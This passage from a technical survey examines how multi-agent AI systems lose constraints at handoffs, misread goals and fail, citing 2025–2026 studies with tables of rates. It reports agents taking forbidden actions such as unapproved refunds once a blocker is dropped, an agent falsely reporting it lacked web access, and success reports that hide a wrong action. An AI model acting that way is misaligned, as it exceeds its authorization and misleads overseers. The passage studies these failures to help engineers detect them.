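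The researchers describe a blocker using four parts (*s*, *q*, *o*, *f*): a stop status, a prerequisite, the authority who can resolve it, and a permitted fallback. In the refund example, these are "do not refund", the approval, the manager and the repair. A handoff preserves the blocker if the action still depends on the prerequisite, and deactivates it if that dependence is weakened or lost.

The handoffs transformed the blocker in five ways:

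- Compression shortens the record.
- Convergence repeats agreement, or descriptions of the action as low-risk, until the objection blends into a consensus.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline first, so the blocker looks like an adjustment to work already under way.
- Ownership deferral leaves the approval for someone later in the chain to sort out.
- Precedent substitution treats a similar past case as permission for this one.

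Each transformed handoff had a matched control, with the same task and model, that passed the blocker on directly.

| Handoff | Preserved | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compression over several stages | 2.8% | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Convergence, with repeated low-risk descriptions | 23.6% | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Convergence, with an apparent consensus | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
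| Plan assimilation, with a plan first | 33.3% | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Plan assimilation, with a deadline first | 65.8% | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Ownership deferral | 23.3% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | 61.7% | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Ownership deferral led to almost twice as many forbidden actions as compression, although it deactivated fewer blockers. Counting damaged handoffs therefore doesn't show which ones are most dangerous. In a separate comparison, a light summary deactivated 25.0% of blockers without causing any forbidden actions. An ordinary two-stage handoff deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs.

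These rates don't show how often agents lose constraints in ordinary work. The researchers introduced the pressures on purpose and simulated each multi-stage chain in a single model response. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats, which made a forbidden action more likely once a blocker had been weakened. Across models, the share of runs with a forbidden action ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.4-mini to 58.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning turned on, counting all conditions, including the controls.

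The preservation scores depend partly on labels that the handoff writer supplied. As a check, five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced them. Their majority judgment on whether the blocker still applied matched the original score in 93.2% of clear cases.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of which no longer presented the blocker as binding. They ran each handoff through two executor setups.

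| Change | Executor recognized the blocker | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| All parts restored except the stop label | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| Handoff unchanged, executor told to check visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Handoff unchanged, stricter authorization prompt | 85.9% | 0.0% |

In another test, adding only the stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to 0.0%, while adding only the prerequisite cut them to 73.4%. An engineer checking a handoff therefore has to confirm that the message still forbids the action, not just that it contains the word "approval".

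Telling the executor to check authorization worked almost as well as repairing the handoff, but it left the message damaged. Another agent that later reads the same message without being told to check authorization could still take the forbidden action.

An engineer can run the same comparison on a real trace by restoring the original constraint to the message, running the receiving agent several times in a test environment, and comparing its actions with runs on the message it received. If the agent stops only when the constraint is restored, losing the constraint in the handoff caused the action. If it acts either way, fixing the message won't be enough.

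### Losses caused by the surrounding code

Information can also disappear before any agent writes a summary. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from detailed Linux logs. In 720 runs, the program around the model cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results for exceeding a length limit. The limit was unnecessary, since the largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window.

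The program cut each result at a fixed number of characters. The fields always came in the same order, so the cut kept the early ones and deleted the late ones. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. Every cut result was also invalid JSON, which a parser would have rejected, but the program gave it to the model as text.

Faults in software that was already running appeared only in the late list. The agent correctly diagnosed 0 to 24 of 60 such faults, depending on the test. It correctly diagnosed 40 to 55 of 60 faults that started a new process and so appeared in the early list. To test whether the cut caused this gap, the researchers fixed the program and then put the cut back, changing nothing else.

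| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 14 of 15 | 53 |
| Cut restored | 15 of 15 | 68 |
| Cut restored, field order reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 |

Reversing the order removed the faulty process from every listing, but the agent still found it because it was the busiest process in the log and came first in other tables the agent built. The missing data made the agent do more work but did not make it less accurate. The agent had no second way to find a less conspicuous fault in a larger log. It was right about that fault in 3 of 6 runs without the cut and 0 of 5 with it. These samples are small, and Sehgal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the cut caused the original gap in accuracy.

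An engineer can't find this loss in a trace that stores only what the model received. The program has to log the tool's full result as well, so that the engineer can compare the two. A safer program cuts between complete rows and reports how many it left out. Two of the seven agent frameworks that the researchers examined cut tool results by position. One kept only the first 500 characters of a result, and the other removed the middle of any result over 20,000 characters.

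The same agent divided its work among helpers, and some of their findings never reached the final decision. Of 554 helpers, 51% stopped exactly at their step limit, and 98 reported nothing. The agent that wrote the diagnosis couldn't tell a helper that had found nothing from one that had failed to report. A required status field would separate "searched and found nothing" from "stopped early", if the program filled it in from the helper's log. The program also dropped old parts of each helper's conversation. In one comparison, raising the limit on retained history from 80,000 to 150,000 characters increased a run's total from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens.

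### When each agent holds private records

Losses are harder to trace when no agent or engineer can see everything. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or organization and held private documents. They sorted the failures into 20 kinds. Some involve deception or competition, but several also occur when the agents have the same goal.

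| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Received but not passed on | A coordinator obtained a legal decision that capped renewal increases at 7% but never sent it to the agent updating the customer's record |
| Limits changed during delegation | A price ceiling or approval requirement disappears, narrows or broadens |
| Wrongly reported missing | A legal memo listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked |
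| False report accepted | An agent with web access said it had none after one tool failed, and the team gave up |
| Origin lost | Nobody can trace the final action to the permission behind it |

The legal memo still earned 0.75 out of 1 from an automatic grader, because the grade covered the whole document. To find the error, an engineer needs a list of the files each agent held. Other agents are unlikely to find it, since Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no agent go back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The researchers used other models to label most of the runs and make no claim about how often each failure occurs.

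### Measuring handoff loss

Handoff loss is the difference in success between an agent that starts from the full record and one that starts from the summary:

*handoff loss* = *S*(full record) − *S*(summary).

The model and the tasks must be the same in both cases. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports the most detailed measurement, which used 56 small text games whose hidden rules an agent had to work out by playing. The score for each game, or "life", ran from 0 to 5. Agents without any information averaged at most 2.21, while those given a 300-character statement of the rules averaged at least 4.61, so a note of that length could hold everything that mattered.

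Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

- **Memory (*M*).** One agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.
- **Record relay (*F*).** A new agent plays each life and receives the complete record of the earlier ones.
- **Compaction relay (*C*).** A new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, but whoever writes the note can read the complete record.
- **Relay (*R*).** A new agent plays each life from a 300-character note, and the writer has seen only the previous note and one life.

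The total loss in a relay then splits into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*).

The first part is the effect of changing the agent, the second is the loss from summarizing the evidence once, and the third is the additional loss from summarizing a summary. The last two add up to handoff loss as defined above.

All six models did worse in the relay than with memory. Over the last four lives, the total loss ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 points, or 19% to 48% of what the memory agent had gained over an uninformed one. For four of the models, the eighth agent in a relay did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life, and for the other two, about as well as a single agent on its second or third.

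Liu measured the three parts for three models, using the ten games in which each model lost the most.

| Part of the loss, in points | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Summarizing the evidence once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Summarizing a summary | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. Choosing the worst ten games probably inflates that share, because some relays will have done badly in those games by chance. Across all 56 games, letting the writer read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that Sol lost, or 61%, compared with 70% in the worst ten.

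Judging from the notes, the record seems to help because some rules, such as what a blinking lamp means, become clear only when an agent compares several lives. An agent that has seen only one life doesn't know that the lamp matters and leaves it out of its note, so the next agent has nothing to compare. In Sol's relays, 89% of the correct facts in one note survived into the next, but only 14% of the facts missing from one note appeared in the next. In games that Sol could solve within two lives, the loss was just 0.03 points.

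In Sun and colleagues' work, the reviewer had already stated the constraint correctly, so the blockers failed for a different reason. Repeating a constraint word for word would keep it from being lost, but only once someone has worked it out.

The measured loss also depends on what counts as success. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that task scores barely changed when researchers forced models with very long context windows to compact early, even though the summaries dropped rules. A test that doesn't check for broken rules can therefore show zero handoff loss even when an important constraint was dropped.

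### When the full record does worse

A full record makes the context longer, and models often make more mistakes in long contexts. Handoff loss can therefore be negative, meaning that an agent does better with a handoff note than with the full record. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, found this when a small model, gpt-oss-20b, kept a running account balance. The model processed twelve transactions, then handled the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a new one that began with a handoff note.

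| Starting point | Average context | Steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 6,200 tokens | 5.2% |
| Note of 137 tokens | about 1,600 tokens | 3.2% |
| Note of 183 tokens | about 1,600 tokens | 2.0% |
| Note of 255 tokens | about 1,600 tokens | 1.8% |

Even the shortest note beat the full history. The raw difference combines two effects, the information that the note lost and the errors that the shorter context prevented. Anchan and Sen separate them with logarithms, which turn the product of the steps' success rates into a sum. Let *G* be the negative logarithm of the chance of getting the whole stretch right, and let *A* be the reduction in *G* that a shorter context would bring if the note lost nothing. They estimated *A* from separate runs that showed how errors increase with context length. The cost of the lost information, which they call the handoff tax, is

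*h* = *G*(note) − *G*(history) + *A*.

For the 183-token note, the difference between the two *G* values is about −0.146 and *A* is 0.172, so *h* is 0.026. The longer context cut the chance of an error-free stretch by about 16%, and the lost information cut it by about 3%. The 95% interval for *h*, −0.11 to 0.16, includes zero, so the note may have lost nothing that mattered.

Notes still helped over whole accounts. A single agent got the final balance right for 49% of accounts with 20 transactions, compared with 64% for a chain of agents that each handled five. For accounts with 100 transactions, the single agent got 0% right and the chain got 10%.

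Unlike Liu's agents, these agents did better without the full record. One likely reason is that writers in the account task knew in advance what later steps would need, because the prompt specified the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Liu's writers didn't know which observations would matter. The models also differed, and a stronger model may handle a long record better.

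The source of the record can matter too. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) studied switches from one model to another partway through a task. Removing the earlier model's history raised the success rate when a stronger model took over and lowered it when a weaker one did.

An engineer can test whether a sentence in a summary affects the next agent by replacing it with neutral filler of about the same length, as *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) does. Because the summary's length barely changes, length is unlikely to explain any difference in the agent's behavior.

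### Free text, fields and links to the record

Structured fields can help preserve a known constraint. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, when compression kept the blocker's fields, it deactivated 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. The other multi-stage compression deactivated 97.2% of blockers and had a forbidden-action rate of 31.9%. The compression methods also differed in wording and number of stages, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

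The fields have to include the constraint, which many summary prompts don't ask for directly. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) compares a general prompt from Anthropic, which asks for details such as the current state and next steps, with a prompt from the agent Pi, which has a section for constraints and preferences. One template in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* has separate headings for rules and approvals, and the summary's writer must record the exact answer to each approval request, or "none". If the refund messages had such a field, a program could block any refund over $100 marked "none". A model could still write "approved" by mistake, so the program should take the value from the approval system.

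Adding fields to a note doesn't help a writer who hasn't understood the evidence. When Liu asked Sol for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the relay scored 1.57 on its worst games, versus 1.65 with an ordinary note. Raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations. A 300-character note scored 3.47 when its writer could read the full record.

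*Handoff Debt* (2026) describes compact notes as a practical middle ground for coding agents that take over unfinished tasks, because a raw trace is informative but can grow without limit. According to Liu, handoff material in that study reduced the next agent's work but had a smaller effect on how many tasks that agent solved.

Structured fields let a program test a message against rules from outside it. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a validator that compares each handoff with a written contract. In one example, an agent passes on a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%, and the validator rejects the message even though it has the right form.

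Such a validator can do harm if its rules are wrong. Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with deliberately inserted errors, and later corrected the results because the original scoring had given credit for false alarms. Of the 94 times Maat stopped a run, 35 were false alarms. If those count as failed work, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. Maat also can't detect that a condition was lost if nobody put it in the contract.

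A message that links to the original record doesn't have to contain everything. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, the problem specification refers to figures and data files by their location. But the agent that runs the simulation receives only the plan written from that specification, so the plan must contain every condition the agent needs. Even when the receiving agent can open the record, it may not know that something is missing. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that saving the full context to a file did not consistently improve on an ordinary summary. Liu's results support giving the record to whoever writes the next summary, which adds nothing to the receiving agent's context.

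If someone has already stated a constraint, a program can copy the original wording into every message. Sun and colleagues' controls did this with the blocker, which survived in all 336 of them, and no forbidden action occurred. However, the copy can go out of date, for example if the manager approves the refund after the first message.

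## Checking that the agent pursued the right goal

Agents can misunderstand an instruction even when it reaches all of them word for word. Suppose a shop manager wants an agent to refund the customers whose twelve returns are waiting in a queue, and tells it, "Clear the September returns." "Clear" can also mean emptying a list, so the agent might close the returns without refunding anyone.

| | What the manager meant | What the agent understood |
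|---|---|---|
| Goal | pay the waiting customers | remove old entries from the queue |
| Plan | list the returns, refund each one, list them again | list the returns, close each one, list them again |
| Calls that change something | `refund_return`, 12 times | `close_return`, 12 times |
| Final check | no September returns are waiting | no September returns are waiting |
| Report to the manager | "I've cleared all 12 September returns" | "I've cleared all 12 September returns" |

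Both runs produce a trace with valid calls, the right twelve returns, current data and no missing steps. The final report is also true under either reading.

Most checks for the other classes of error need a statement of what should have happened, such as the required steps or the right end state. If that statement comes from the agent's plan, it contains any mistake the agent made in reading the user's goal. The check then compares the trace only with the plan, so it passes if the agent follows the plan faithfully, even when the plan is for the wrong goal. In the lamp exchange, an agent that misreads $50 as the limit for each lamp will check that $48 is below $50 and go ahead.

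A rule that doesn't depend on the plan can still catch the error. If the shop requires a refund for every accepted return, comparing the records with that rule reveals the twelve customers who didn't get one.

### Three sources of a wrong goal

An agent can misread a clear request, guess at missing information, or accept a misleading explanation. The examples below are invented.

| Source | Request | What the agent does | Evidence of the intended meaning |
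|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, misread | "Refund the 12 customers waiting on September returns" | closes the returns without paying | the request itself |
| Missing information | "Clear the September returns" | closes the returns without paying | earlier messages, past practice or the manager's answer |
| Misleading explanation | "Refund emails aren't arriving because the mail server is down. Please fix it" | restarts a server that was working | a test of whether the emails now arrive |

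The agent is at fault when it misreads a clear request. When the manager leaves out information, the agent shares the fault if it could have looked it up or asked for it. If the developer gave the agent no way to do either, much of the fault is the developer's.

A user who gives an agent a misleading explanation has usually made an honest mistake, but the agent is at fault if it accepts the explanation without testing it. For example, a manager might say that emails aren't arriving because the server is broken. The manager wants the emails to arrive, and the broken server is only a theory about why they don't. An engineer should therefore judge the run by whether the emails arrive.

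Evidence of what the requester intended has to come from outside the agent's account. If an agent was asked to "clear" a refund queue, a message from that morning about customers complaining of late refunds would help settle what "clear" meant. The agent's statement that its goal was to empty the queue only shows how it interpreted the request.

### Vague and missing instructions

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when different parts of a request are unclear. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as counting the lines in a file or setting directory permissions, and wrote seven versions of each. One version specified everything, and each of the other six made one of the goal, the context (such as which inputs to use) or the constraints vague or left it out. In the line-counting task, the version with a vague goal asked for "a suitable summary" of the file,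 while the version with no goal only named the file and listed some restrictions.

Programs scored every version against the original task. A run counted as completed if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if the agent broke none of the original constraints. Each of five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs.

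| Version | Completed | Compliant | Both | Asked a question | Both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
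| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

An agent given only a file's name can't determine that someone wants a line count, and if it stops to ask, the run counts as incomplete. The low completion rates therefore don't measure how often agents make errors.

The constraint rows show a less visible problem. When the request omitted the constraints, agents completed about as many tasks as with full instructions, but every completed run broke an omitted rule. This is partly a result of the study's design. For example, one scheduling request told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, although the original task prohibited that material. With vague constraints, 38.6% of runs completed the task but broke a constraint, and an engineer who checked only for finished work would pass all of them.

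Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. Let *C* be 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 otherwise, let *J* be 1 if the run was both completed and compliant, and let *F* be the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. The estimate for each run is

(1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

This assumes the answer would supply everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Even under these favorable assumptions, answers would help little when constraints are missing, because the agents asked in only 4.9% of those runs.

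Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. On 27 tasks with suitable records, the agent called a tool that served an alternative goal in 72.8% of runs with a vague goal, 27.2% with no goal and 4.9% with full instructions. The agent still completed the intended task in some of these runs. When the goal was missing, it more often stopped before the final action, which is easier to notice. On a larger set of 47 tasks, 112 runs with no goal ended unfinished without breaking a constraint, but the agent had asked a question in only 55 of them.

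### Differences between models and harnesses

Good results on clear requests did not predict good results on unclear ones. In the table below, the first column gives results for the fully specified tasks, and the other columns give averages across the six unclear versions.

| Model or harness | Success on clear requests | Completed unclear requests | Completed them and complied | Asked a question |
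|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 39.2% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 35.7% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 49.0% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 41.5% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 35.4% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Codex | 81.0% | 45.9% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 79.9% | 37.0% | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| NullClaw | 76.1% | 36.9% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 40.9% | 20.7% | 8.5% |

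The two GPT models did best on clear requests and worst on unclear ones. Agents asked questions far more often in NullClaw than in the other harnesses. NanoBot had the lowest average success rate on unclear requests, but it also had both the highest rate among the 20 combinations of model and harness (30.6%, with GLM-5.3) and the lowest (4.9%, with GPT-5.6 Luna). Developers therefore have to test unclear requests on the combination they plan to use.

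Some runs failed because of the 300-second limit on each run, not because of the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time before completing the task in 17.5% of its runs on unclear requests.

### When repeated runs agree on the wrong task

Running an agent several times and comparing the results may seem like a way to catch a misreading. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, found cases where it would not. They deleted details from well-specified tasks, then ran agents several times on each altered request and sorted the requests by the results:

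- **Outcome-critical:** every run failed.
- **Divergent:** some runs succeeded, and the end states differed.
- **Benign:** every run succeeded, so the agents could infer the missing detail.
- **New task:** every run failed the original test, but all reached the same end state, and a language model judged that they had done what the altered request asked.

If the request "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" lost its age range, every run would return all users, which is a sensible answer to the remaining words. The agreement between runs would give false confidence if the user still wanted the age range. When building their benchmark, Pu and colleagues removed 18 of 233 altered requests based on simulated office work because these had become new tasks instead of requests with missing information. A user who forgets to mention the age range can produce the same situation.

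The final set contains 285 altered requests. A simulated user had the deleted details and answered questions only about them. On 100 requests from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, letting the model ask questions recovered much of the lost performance. The table shows how often a model succeeded in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Original request | Details deleted, no questions possible | Details deleted, questions possible | Runs with a question |
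|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(The paper gives conflicting figures for a fifth model, Gemini 3 Pro.) The drop after deletion is large partly because the researchers deliberately chose half of these requests from those that agents had always failed.

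Asking helped less where agents could find the missing details themselves. On coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and succeeded on 79% of the altered requests whether or not it could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". They report that vague phrases often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting a detail completely could make the gap easier to notice. Huang and colleagues' results for goals fit this pattern. Agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was vague, although they succeeded less often.

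### The cost of needless questions

An agent that asks about everything would catch more misreadings but waste the user's time. Pu and colleagues tested this trade-off by changing how Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user. Without asking questions, the agent passed an average of 39.3% of a task's checkpoints.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
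| Busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer, do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

Moving from the busy user to no description added 62 questions and 6.6 points, about nine questions per point. Moving from no description to the waiting user added 80 questions but only 2.3 points, about 35 per point. Pu and colleagues did not measure how much time or attention a question takes from a person, so a developer can't tell from these figures when additional questions stop being worthwhile.

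A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for too much information in 38% of the runs where it asked any questions, and too little in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%.

As with Babu and Indukuri's gate, whether asking a clarifying question is worthwhile depends on how much worse a mistake would be than an interruption. It also depends on how likely the agent is to have misread the goal, which is hard for the agent to estimate because a request it has misread may still seem clear.

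### When the user explains the problem wrongly

An agent might notice that details are missing, but a wrong explanation puts something plausible in their place. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *MIRAGE-Bench* using SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects.

In one case, a user reported that a scoring function averaged over the wrong categories. The user thought this happened whenever the list of requested categories included category 0. According to Zhang and colleagues, the function was ignoring the list. The agent accepted the user's explanation and added a special rule for category 0. A check that the code now handled category 0 differently would have passed, even though the function still ignored the list.

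The researchers then created more cases of this kind. They chose bugs that at least three of five models had fixed. They used the language model o4-mini to add a plausible but wrong diagnosis to each bug report. An agent worked on the altered report until it had gathered the relevant facts. The researchers froze the run there and asked each model under test for the next step.

These cases belong to a group of tests with poorly specified instructions. Among the models that completed the tests, the share of next steps that clearly followed those instructions ranged from 20.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 49.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. o4-mini scored the steps, and it agreed with human labels on 75.6% of a sample from the whole benchmark. Each test ended after one step, so an agent that went wrong might have recovered after running the code. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe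 current agents.

### Ways to catch a wrong goal

Asking for clarification works only if the agent notices that the request is unclear and asks before taking any action that depends on the answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs with no stated goal, the agent listed its tools and read the permission policy, then asked which permissions the user wanted before changing anything.

An agent can also restate its goal and wait for confirmation, so that the user can catch a misreading the agent hasn't noticed. The restatement has to describe the outcome in new words. If the agent writes "I'm about to clear 12 returns from September", the manager would probably approve it, because the message repeats the ambiguous word "clear". Writing "I'm about to close 12 returns without paying the customers" exposes the mistake. However, every confirmation interrupts the user, even when the agent was right,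 and a hurried manager may approve without reading.

Making the agent's actions reversible limits the damage but doesn't reveal the error. The manager could reopen the twelve returns, but the queue is empty and the agent has reported success, so the manager may not learn of the mistake until a customer complains. It works better for the agent to draft the twelve closures and leave the manager to submit them, because the manager then has a chance to see what will happen.

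After the run, an engineer can compare the result with the user's original request rather than with the plan. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the user wanted six laptops with a setting that the online store didn't offer. The agent chose the right laptop and quantity, then moved to place the order without mentioning the setting. Comparing that order with the request would reveal the omission, even if the plan had also left out the setting.

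The person or model making the comparison should write down the expected result before seeing the plan. Ma and colleagues' remedy for judging values follows the same principle, with a separate model working out the expected value without seeing the proposed one. If two readers expect different results from the same request, the agent should ask the user what they meant. Readers who agree may still have misread the request in the same way, as can happen with repeated runs.

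The evidence for these options is uneven. Pu and colleagues used a simulated user to measure the benefit of asking. Huang and colleagues recommend asking before any action that depends on an unclear requirement, but did not test this. Neither group tested restating the goal or acting reversibly, so the case for those two rests on reasoning.

### What a judge can recover from a trace

A language model that reviews a trace can look for a wrong goal, but only with the right comparison. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, separate the possible comparisons in their Goal-Plan-Action framework. Most of the researchers work at Snowflake, a company that sells a data agent. Three of their seven measures bear directly on misread goals:

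- **Plan adherence** compares the agent's actions with its plan.
- **Plan quality** compares the plan with the user's goal.
- **Goal fulfillment** compares the final result with the user's goal.

An agent that misreads "Clear the September returns" and closes the twelve returns still gets full marks for plan adherence. Only the other two measures could reveal the misreading, but a judge has to apply them using the same instruction, which fits both readings.

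Jia and colleagues built a separate judge for each measure and tested the judges on 59 traces in which people had labeled 281 errors. Together, the judges found 95% of the errors, but the judge for plan quality was much weaker. It found 10 of the 14 plan-quality errors, and its published precision implies that it also raised 17 flags that matched no labeled error. Some of those flags may have marked real errors that the labelers missed. The judge for plan adherence found 58 of 65 errors. The main results include no accuracy figure for goal fulfillment.

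Many traces don't contain a plan. Jia and colleagues left out both plan measures for two of the agents they studied, a coding agent and Snowflake's data agent, because neither wrote its plan into the trace. A developer can reduce this problem by having the agent record how it interprets the goal before its first action. An engineer can then compare that record with the request instead of inferring the goal from the calls.

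A judge can sometimes check the agent's goal from the request and the calls alone. For the data agent, Jia and colleagues told two judges to check whether each database query matched the user's request. On a three-point scale, one judge agreed with the human scores on 13 of 17 traces and the other on 15. The sample is small, and the human reviewers also had to infer what the user wanted.

If the request is clear, a judge can spot a misreading from the trace. If the request included a wrong explanation, the judge also needs to test the software, because the agent may have reasoned correctly from a false premise. For the September returns, a judge can report that the request had two readings and that the agent chose one without asking, but an engineer still has to ask the manager which was right.

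## Estimating how common each class is

An engineer who can review only a few runs needs to know which of the seven classes to look for first. Researchers have counted agent failures in several large collections of runs, but each group used its own categories and its own total for calculating percentages. The choice of total matters because an error that causes 30% of failed runs affects only 3% of all runs in a pipeline where one run in ten fails.

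### What caused 170 failed runs

The 170 failed runs that Barke and colleagues annotated fit the seven classes best, because each run has one label for its critical failure. The set combines 39 retail runs from *τ*-bench; 42 runs of Flash, a system that diagnoses cloud incidents; 44 runs of Magentic-One; and 45 runs from two earlier datasets. The annotators sorted the failures into nine categories, and their published percentages convert to these counts.

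| Category | Runs | Nearest of the seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 52 | misread or misleading tool result |
| Instruction or plan not followed | 41 | dropped step |
| Underspecified intent | 21 | misread goal, if the agent guessed |
| Invented, altered or omitted information | 17 | several |
| Misread intent | 13 | misread goal |
| Blocked by a safety policy or access limit | 10 | none |
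| System failure | 8 | none |
| No tool for the request | 6 | none |
| Invalid call | 1 | none |

The counts add up to 169 because the percentages for the last group account for only 44 of its 45 runs.

A schema check could have stopped only one of these 169 critical failures. Malformed calls may still have been common in the runs, because an error counts as critical only if the agent never recovers from it. An agent that receives an error message can usually correct its call, as most retries in Verma's study did.

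Another 24 runs failed because of a block, a system fault or a missing tool, and such failures often leave a visible sign. The other 144 runs (85%) are in categories that can contain well-formed errors. That share falls to 73% if agents in the underspecified runs stopped for lack of information, because those failures would also have been visible.

The largest category, misread tool output, makes up 31% of the total and matches one of the seven classes fairly well. It covers agents that reasoned wrongly about a result, but not tools that returned a misleading result. The category for instructions and plans matches dropped steps less closely because it also includes unplanned actions.

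The table has no separate category for wrong referents, wrong values, stale observations or losses at a handoff, so it is not evidence that these four classes are rare. If an agent emailed the wrong Alex, an annotator might call it misread output, misread intent or invented information, depending on what came before. The definition of invented information includes leaving out relevant facts without justification, so some handoff losses may be among those 17 runs.

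### Shares that don't carry over

The mix of causes varies widely between systems. Underspecified intent caused 13 of the 39 *τ*-bench failures but none in Magentic-One. Blocks caused nine Magentic-One failures and none in *τ*-bench. Misread output varied less, causing between 21% and 34% of failures in each of the four groups.

*EAGER* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of three other systems into seven types. Only two types occurred in more than one system. Wrong code accounted for 48% of failures in one coding system and 46% in another, but none in the third system, which diagnosed faults. Some of this difference is inevitable, since only the fault-diagnosis system could make an error in a metrics query. The samples also seem small, because the percentages fit totals of 29, 19 and 39 failures. Still, a developer who used failure rates from one of these systems to decide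 which errors to look for in another would often look for the wrong ones.

### Fourteen failure modes in multi-agent systems

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues built a much larger collection, with 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. Six experts studied about 150 traces to develop MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled the whole collection, and people also labeled 210 of the traces. The October 2025 version of the paper gives these frequencies.

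| Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|
| Repeating a step | 15.7% |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Not recognizing that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Verifying the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Skipping some or all of the verification | 8.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Assuming something instead of asking | 6.8% |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% |
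| Losing context | 2.8% |
| Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Stepping outside its role | 1.5% |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% |

These figures add up to 100% even though a single trace can show several modes, so they appear to be shares of all labels, not of runs. Skipped verification and early stopping, the modes closest to a dropped step, together make up 14.4%. No mode specifically covers a misread tool result, the most common cause in Barke and colleagues' set. A class's rank therefore depends partly on whether the researchers gave it a category.

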